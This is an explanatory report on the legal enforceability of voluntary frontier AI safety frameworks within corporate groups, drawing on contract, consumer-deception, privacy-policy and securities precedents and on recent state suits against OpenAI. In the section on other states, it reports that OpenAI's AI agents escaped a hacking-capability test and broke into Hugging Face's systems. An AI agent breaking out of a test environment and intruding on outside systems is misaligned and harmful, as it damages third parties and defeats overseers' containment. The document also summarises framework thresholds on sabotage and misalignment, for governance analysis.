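# Legal enforceability of voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks within a corporate group

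## What are frontier AI safety frameworks, and what would make one binding?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model sets out how it will assess and limit the model's catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. "Frontier" means at or near the limit of what current AI systems can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. When it rewrote its framework, Anthropic (2026) recalled that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within months of the first.

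The frameworks began as voluntary public promises about safety. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to write and publish such documents. A developer may therefore have two frameworks. Anthropic, for example, has its voluntary policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote with those laws in mind.

A framework is *binding* if it creates a legal duty for an identified person. A company can follow a framework for years without having such a duty. The framework is *enforceable* if someone also has the right to bring a claim over a breach and a remedy is available. It matters which person has the duty because many frontier developers belong to a corporate group (a parent company and the companies it controls), and the law treats each company in the group as a separate person.

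### What a framework contains

Anthropic's framework is a convenient example because the company publishes every version with a log of changes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, calls the policy "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". It starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic sets mitigations, or measures to reduce the risk, for each threshold and separates those it plans to carry out itself from those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt.

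| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve existing protections: filters that block dangerous requests, vetted access for trusted users, adversarial testing, security controls | A strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the model makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
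| A model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | Extend those protections to more uses, and share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers | The same argument, extended to well-funded attackers |
| An AI system has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe | Report on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage |
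| AI fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed reports | An argument that also covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anyone looking for a legal duty has to read the two right-hand columns differently. Anthropic makes recommendations for the industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it attaches caveats to several of its own plans. For example, it expects to meet the recommended standard on known weapons but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

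Deciding whether a threshold has been met also takes much judgement, as the threshold for AI research shows. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic may rely on a doubling that it has observed or on one that it expects.

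The evaluations feed into a Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Each report covers the evidence on what the models can do, the protections in place, the remaining risk and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the last is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

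Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with power to elect directors. The board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other developers' models already pose. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Employees can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

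These are real constraints inside the company. But Anthropic chose to involve the outside reviewers and auditors, and the policy lets none of them stop a release.

### Three rounds of pledges to governments

Companies wrote these frameworks against a background of promises to governments. The first round came in July 2023, when the White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recount, eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised:

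- to test their models for dangerous capabilities, with internal and external testers
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- to report publicly on capabilities and limitations
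- to research risks to society
- to apply AI to society's greatest challenges

The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other best models then available. The companies called the commitments voluntary and said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. No company had to publish a framework at this stage, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies.

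The second round produced the frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, a public database of AI governance documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included most of the first White House group, Elon Musk's xAI, and several companies from outside the United States, among them Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and Zhipu.ai. Each committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the organisation would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they could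 not keep its risks below the thresholds.

That is the strongest sentence in any of the three texts, but it appears under the heading of "voluntary commitments", and the signatories could still let their approaches "evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic has treated its framework as part of how it meets such pledges. When Anthropic (2025) summarized its work on its voluntary commitments, it listed the Responsible Scaling Policy first under risk assessment.

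The third text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to hold a model back, so the accord is weaker in that respect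 than the Seoul text.

In the passages quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and say their companies are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the same report, but a court cannot enforce a purely moral obligation.

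### Whether the companies kept the 2023 promises

Unenforceable promises can still change behaviour, and enough time has passed since the 2023 commitments to check whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on them. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them; the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

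The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). The next nine companies scored between 36.7% and 53.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety.

Results varied even more between commitments. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92.2%, but many earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, for which Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits their counts, because with eleven zeros and no company earning full marks on the three indicators, the average cannot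 exceed about 21%.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, not everything they did, so a zero is weak evidence of a broken promise. Companies promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reporting, and they may have sound reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The disagreements between the two scorers are more useful to a lawyer, because the researchers trace many of them to the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Two careful readers of the same documents could disagree about whether a company had done that, and a judge would have the same difficulty.

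### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause

Even a precise promise is weak if the company that made it can replace it. Anthropic's early framework required the company to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. An edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the 2026 rewrite allowed the company to deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were ready. In its changelog entry for October 2024, Anthropic summarized this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

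Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, replaced that general commitment with promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors. Under the policy as it stood in July 2026, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach it. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and its own protections fall short of theirs. In other cases, it "would strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

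Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not confidently say the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest capability levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". An argument about collective action underlies all three reasons. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought that would be worse.

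In a list of complaints reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the new version of Anthropic's policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. He adds that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on internal model use, alongside its main policy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting California's law and delaying one of its models. thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were large but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

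Both men may be right about Anthropic's conduct, but that doesn't settle the legal point. The company changed its most important promise through a procedure it had written itself, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the result. No regulator, customer or other signatory of the Seoul commitments had to agree. Anthropic could also argue that it honoured those commitments, since it publicly explained its change of approach.

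Smaller changes happen the same way. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. The extension may have had good technical grounds, since Anthropic believed that rushing made the tests worse, but few people who owe a legal duty can extend their own deadlines.

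Anthropic also decides when its own thresholds apply. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 the company told investors it might imminently meet the AI research threshold and was considering changes to the policy. On 10 November, Anthropic filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest released model, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the duty to obtain an outside review applies to a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, so the company's own finding triggers the duty.

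Anthropic may still stop voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei also called for a law under which regulators could block dangerous training and releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's own steps under the heading "voluntary actions". Anthropic chose to delay, and no outsider could have used the policy to force it to do so.

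### Who made the promise

The three pledges list their signatories under brand names such as Google, OpenAI and xAI, but only a legal person can owe a duty or appear in court. The law recognises both human beings and companies as persons. Each company owns its own property, makes its own contracts and owes its own debts, a principle called separate legal personality. In the classic English case, *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), a bootmaker had sold his business to a company that he controlled almost entirely. When the company failed, the House of Lords held that he was not liable for its debts. The same principle applies when the shareholder is another company. A parent does not become a party to a subsidiary's promises merely by owning all its shares, and two subsidiaries of one parent are not liable for each other's obligations. Courts treat companies in a group as separate by default,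 though they make exceptions.

A single brand can cover several legal entities, as Google's does. Google DeepMind, which publishes a safety framework, is a research division that Google formed in 2023 by merging its Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Google LLC is a subsidiary of Alphabet Inc., and Pichai, who signed the 2026 accord for Google, is chief executive of both.

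OpenAI is structured differently. Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. It did not yet exist in its present form when OpenAI signed the White House and Seoul pledges.

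xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 as an independent company, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. Buying a company's shares does not by itself make the buyer a party to the company's earlier promises. Whether SpaceX has taken on any of xAI's promises depends on what SpaceX has done since the purchase.

Even with a simpler corporate structure, it can be unclear which companies a framework covers. Anthropic (2026) gave its full legal name, Anthropic, PBC, when it announced its plan to sell shares to the public. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "we" and "Anthropic" without listing the companies those words cover.

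A fictional group makes the consequences easier to follow. It has four companies:

- **Parent** owns all the shares in the other three and appoints their directors.
- **Lab** trains the models and published the group's safety framework.
- **Sales** sells customers access to the models and signs the contracts with them.
- **Overseas**, in another country, fine-tunes the models (trains them further on new data) and uses the results internally.

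Suppose that Lab's framework says "We will not use a model that passes the biological threshold until our safeguards are in place." Overseas takes a copy of such a model, fine-tunes it in a way that weakens the safeguards, and uses it for its own research. Lab had promised not to do this, but the company that did it was Overseas, which had made no promise. Parent could have prevented it with one instruction, but its name is not on the document. Sales was not involved.

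### Five questions to ask of any framework

Whether anyone in that group has broken a legal duty depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **What is the duty?** There has to be a rule of law that attaches to the promise, and the promise has to be definite enough that a court can tell a breach from compliance. "We will not use a model until our safeguards are in place" might pass; "we aim to lead the industry" would not. A statute can supply the rule, as some US states now do by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

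2. **Who owes it?** The answer must be a legal person, so "the group" will not do. In the example it may be Lab alone, and then the conduct of Overseas matters only if Lab was responsible for controlling it.

3. **Who can enforce it?** A customer of Sales has a contract, but with Sales. A member of the public whom the model endangers has no contract with anybody. Sometimes only a public official has the right to act, as under the agreement that OpenAI reached with California's attorney general.

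4. **With what remedy?** Compensation after a catastrophe is worth little if the harm exceeds everything the company owns. An order that stops Overseas from running the model would be worth much more, if a court with power over Overseas were willing to make it. A fine lies somewhere in between and depends on its size.

5. **Who can change it?** If Lab's board can delete the sentence on Monday and Overseas can start work on Tuesday, the promise protected people only for as long as Lab wished. A duty lasts longer if a change needs someone else's consent, or at least a period of notice in which others can object.

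## Can general law hold a company to its voluntary framework?

A promise can have legal effect even if no AI statute mentions it. Four bodies of general law might apply to a safety framework. Contract law protects the other party to a bargain, deception law protects customers, securities law protects investors, and negligence law protects people who suffer harm. Deception law has the best record of the four, because US regulators have used it since the late 1990s against companies that broke voluntary privacy promises.

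### Contract

In US and English law a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and an exchange in which each side gives or promises something. Both sides must appear to intend a legal commitment, and the terms must be definite enough for a court to recognise a breach.

A company can make such an offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), an English company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. The company added that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and won her £100. The advertisement set out what readers had to do to get the money, so anyone who did it had a contract with the company.

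A safety framework does not require its readers to do anything, so someone who only reads Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has not accepted an offer or given Anthropic anything in return. Anthropic also labels the policy voluntary, which makes it hard to argue that the company appeared to intend a contract. It also keeps the power to rewrite the policy, and US courts often treat a promise as illusory, and refuse to enforce it, if the person who made it can withdraw it at will.

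Airline passengers tried a similar argument with privacy policies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, despite a privacy statement on its website. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim because it regarded the statement as general company policy and the passengers did not claim to have read it before buying their tickets. The following year, a New York court was more open to finding a contract in JetBlue's privacy policy, but it dismissed that case too because the passengers could not show that the disclosure had caused them any loss. A customer suing over a safety framework would face both difficulties, since few customers read a framework before buying and a court could not easily put a monetary value on a slightly higher risk of catastrophe.

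US courts sometimes enforce a promise even when nothing was given in return, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The person who made the promise must have had reason to expect that someone would rely on it, and whoever relied on it must have done so reasonably and been harmed as a result. A hospital that built its systems around a developer's published safeguards might make such a claim. The developer would answer that nobody could reasonably rely on a document it had openly reserved the right to change.

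A customer with bargaining power can avoid most of these problems by writing the framework into its own contract. The clause would attach a dated version, forbid the supplier to weaken it without the customer's consent, and let the customer inspect records and end the contract after a breach. The clause needs to be explicit because standard terms often state that the written contract is the entire agreement, which excludes promises the supplier has published elsewhere.

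Such a clause binds only the companies that sign it, which in the fictional group would normally mean Sales. Sales can promise that Lab and Overseas will follow the framework, and will then owe the customer compensation if they do not. But the customer still has no claim against Overseas, and Sales may own very little. A careful customer would want Lab or Parent to sign as well.

A government buyer can use the same clause and has a stronger remedy if the company breaches it. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor may owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, if it knowingly claims payment while hiding a breach that would have mattered to the decision to pay. Employees who know of the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

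Members of the public usually cannot enforce a government contract, even one meant to benefit them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the federal government that capped drug prices for certain clinics. The Supreme Court did not let a county that ran such clinics sue over alleged overcharging. The case was easier to decide because the agreements repeated duties already in a statute, and a government could give outsiders an express right to sue. Without that right, the safety clause constrains the company only while the government is willing to enforce it.

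### Deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, does not need a contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
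- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, which helps its case when the claims come from a safety framework.

State laws use similar tests. In Florida, a company deceives consumers if what it says, does or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable person and put that person at a disadvantage. Many states also let private individuals sue, which section 5 does not.

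A developer has two good defences. The first is that the wording is too vague to be false. A regulator would struggle to disprove "We are committed to safety" because it describes an attitude. The second is that the framework is not aimed at consumers. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help probably hasn't read a long document about biological weapons and automated AI research. A business customer that compares suppliers' safety policies before buying would be a better witness for the regulator.

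Nike used a version of the second defence in California. Marc Kasky, an activist, alleged that Nike's press releases and letters contained false statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the statements, which it had made as part of a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech because Nike was describing its own business to potential buyers. State law on false advertising could therefore apply. The parties settled the next year, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

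*Kasky v. Nike* is relevant to corporate groups because Nike faced a claim over its own description of the conduct of other companies, which owned the factories. If Lab tells customers that no company in its group uses models without safeguards, but Overseas does, Lab has made a false statement about Overseas. A regulator could act against Lab without first showing that Overseas had promised anything.

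### Lessons from privacy policies

US companies began publishing privacy policies in the 1990s, often without any law requiring them to. The FTC reasoned that a company that publishes a policy is telling consumers how it will behave, and deceives them if it behaves differently.

In 2002 the drug company Eli Lilly settled FTC charges over an email that revealed the addresses of 669 subscribers to a reminder service for people taking Prozac. Lilly had promised to protect their privacy. The leak was an accident, but the FTC alleged that Lilly had failed to take the precautions its promise implied, such as proper training and checks. The same year, Microsoft settled FTC charges that it had overstated the security of its Passport login service. The FTC did not need a data breach to bring that case. By the same logic, a regulator could challenge a false claim about AI safeguards before anyone is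 hurt.

In *Gateway Learning* (2004), the FTC objected that a company had applied a revised privacy policy to information it had collected under the old one. Gateway, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then rented the information to marketers and revised its policy to allow this.

That precedent would give only limited protection against a rewritten safety framework. Gateway still held data that customers gave it in reliance on the earlier promise. An AI customer who paid for a year's access because of a promised safeguard might have a similar complaint for that year. After that, the developer can drop the safeguard if it says so clearly, much as Anthropic published the changes to its pledge to pause.

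These companies settled, so the cases show what the FTC was willing to allege more than what courts would accept. The FTC also has weak remedies for a first violation of section 5. It generally cannot fine a company unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an existing order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's most direct way of getting money back for consumers.

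An order can also fail because its terms are too vague. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the order did not tell the company specifically what to do or stop doing. An order to follow a safety framework would have the same defect if the framework is full of phrases such as "strong argument" and "significantly more likely". The FTC would have to translate those phrases into tests, records and deadlines.

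### A voluntary scheme with enforcement built in

The EU–US Data Privacy Framework deliberately relies on the same reasoning. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. Since July 2023, a US company has been able to receive data from the EU if it certifies to the US Department of Commerce, and declares publicly, that it follows a set of privacy principles. Joining is voluntary, but once a company has made the declaration, the FTC can treat a failure to follow the principles as deception under section 5. The Department of Transportation has the same role for airlines.

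The scheme solves several problems that AI safety frameworks leave open. All members promise to follow the same principles, so none can write an easier version for itself. The Department of Commerce keeps a public list, and each company must renew its certification every year and name the US subsidiaries it covers. A company that leaves must keep protecting any data it received as a member and still holds. But a foreign affiliate outside the jurisdiction of the two US enforcement agencies cannot certify, so Overseas would need some other arrangement.

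Companies join because membership makes it easier to do business with Europe. A similar scheme for AI safety would need a comparable reward, such as eligibility for government contracts. It would also need a common text. The Seoul commitments did not provide one because they let each company choose its own thresholds.

### How a consent order turns a promise into a duty

Many FTC investigations end in a consent order, in which the company accepts specific duties without necessarily admitting that it broke the law. The company can no longer change those duties on its own, and it faces civil penalties if it breaches them. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC carried no fine, but in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order.

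In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public or shared it. It paid no fine, but the settlement order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme with outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. Both cases concerned promises about users' control over their own information, but Facebook owed a penalty in the second because an order covered those promises by then.

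The 2019 order also changed how Facebook was run. It required:

- a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy
- a privacy review of each new or modified product before launch
- an independent assessor to check the programme every two years
- regular certifications of compliance from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and from designated compliance officers

Someone who signs a false certification could face civil or criminal penalties. No existing AI framework gives outsiders comparable power over a chief executive.

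The order's wording covers both Facebook's own conduct and its conduct through businesses it controls. When the FTC announced the settlement, it explained that the privacy programme covered WhatsApp and Instagram. Facebook could not avoid the order by moving a product into a subsidiary, because the duty was Facebook's own and it had to use its control over the subsidiaries to fulfil it.

That technique works only downwards, from a parent to the companies it controls. An order naming Parent would cover what Parent does through Lab, Sales and Overseas. An order naming Lab alone would not reach Overseas, because Lab does not control its sister company. A court might still act against Overseas if it knew about the order and helped Lab break it, but proving that is much harder than naming Parent at the start. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation could also dispute the FTC's authority over it, because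 the FTC Act covers companies that operate for their own profit or that of their members.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida has brought the most detailed government case that relies on a safety framework. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* counts ten claims: four for deceptive or unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraud and one for public nuisance.

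Most of Florida's allegations concern harm to individual users of ChatGPT, including suicide, violence and addiction. The state refers to OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in claiming that the company falsely represented that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut months of necessary testing to one week. It quotes an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team that the process was "squeezed". It contrasts this with the framework, which it describes as requiring extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors.

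OpenAI could reply that those requirements did not apply because it rated GPT-4o a medium risk, and that the framework deals with catastrophic risks, while Florida's examples involve other kinds of harm. Florida could win without proving a breach of the framework, because it could rely on advertisements, blog posts and other assurances of safety. This strengthens its consumer case but makes the suit a weaker test of whether frameworks are enforceable.

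The Florida Attorney General deals with OpenAI's group structure by suing each company and describing its role:

| Company | Role alleged by Florida |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Governs the organisation, sets its subsidiaries' policies and publishes the specifications for its models |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Builds, markets and distributes the products |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns and controls the core intellectual property |
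| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo, which benefits from that company's work |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Runs development and commercialisation, and manages ChatGPT subscriptions |

Florida makes these allegations mainly to show that its courts have jurisdiction over each company. If OpenAI contests them, the state will need evidence of what each company did. Suing all five at least means Florida doesn't have to work out which company made which promise before it has seen internal documents. The state's consumer statute also covers nonprofits, so Florida avoids the gap in the FTC's authority over the foundation.

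Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as...* compares the case with New Mexico's against Meta, in which a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 each. At Florida's maximum, the penalty for the same number of violations would be $750 million. The total would depend heavily on what a court counts as one violation.

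In the first months of the case, the parties disputed which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that a claim about children's data depended on federal law. Dickerson (2026) reported in September, in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, that a federal judge had sent it back to the state court.

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the terms. One would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, a term that follows directly from the deception claim. Another would stop it from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. That term would be harder to justify because it covers every future model and goes well beyond correcting false statements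 about an existing product. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction as a request.

### The other states and the FTC

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out tasks on computers by themselves, escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from 14 other states wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

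They asked OpenAI to preserve documents, including any policy or protocol for keeping evaluations safe. They also asked it to stop tests that push its models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. The letter contains no accusation that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, and it cannot compel the company to stop testing. But it puts OpenAI on notice that a court could punish it for destroying evidence.

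Alabama followed with a subpoena for documents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August that he was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. If the documents show that OpenAI's testing differed from what it told customers, the inquiry could become an ordinary deception case. Without a misleading statement, the states would have to argue that the testing itself was unfair, which generally means showing that it caused serious harm that consumers could not avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh. A framework would still be useful evidence, because it could show that OpenAI knew of the danger and considered stronger precautions practicable.

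On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer laws, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Arkansas is also seeking restrictions on advanced testing and on the development of self-improving models. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that each state alleges OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. Like Florida, these states are relying mainly on promises OpenAI made to ordinary users.

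The FTC confirmed its own investigation on 30 September. A senior official told ABC News that it concerned unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and content about privacy policies, and the FTC also plans to question top executives.

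Those are the documents an agency would need to compare a company's public claims with its conduct. The FTC made a similar request in an earlier investigation of OpenAI. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* records that the agency asked for all advertisements and public statements about OpenAI's products' capabilities, and for everything the company had told the public about their risks. A request for documents does not establish a violation, and *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the FTC had not said whether it had found one when the latest inquiry became public.

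### Securities law

Investors can sue a company for misleading them under Rule 10b-5, the general US rule against securities fraud. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of material fact, and that the statement caused them a loss. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The company can be liable for a material error in that document even if it acted honestly.

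Courts dismiss many claims because the statement was puffery, meaning praise or optimism too vague for an investor to rely on. Two cases show how courts distinguish puffery from statements an investor can rely on.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Investors sued the owner, Massey Energy, over its claims to put safety first and over accident rates that they said were misleading. Massey argued that its general statements about safety were puffery, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2012. Massey had repeatedly presented safety as central to its business and backed this up with figures that investors could check. The case later settled for $265 million, paid by Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey after the explosion.

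Hewlett-Packard won a similar argument over its code of conduct. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had broken the code, and investors claimed that the company had misled them by promoting its ethical standards. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them, holding that the code set out how people ought to behave and did not guarantee that everyone would. The court also thought investors were unlikely to attach importance to a code that securities regulations effectively required the company to publish.

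A safety framework contains both aspirations and factual claims. "We aim to develop AI responsibly" resembles Hewlett-Packard's code. A claim that the company completed an evaluation on a certain date, or that a model scored below a threshold, is closer to Massey's accident rate. As more states require developers to publish frameworks, companies may repeat Hewlett-Packard's argument that it published its code merely to comply with a requirement. That would be a weak defence of a false test result, because a duty to publish a document does not make its factual claims any less important.

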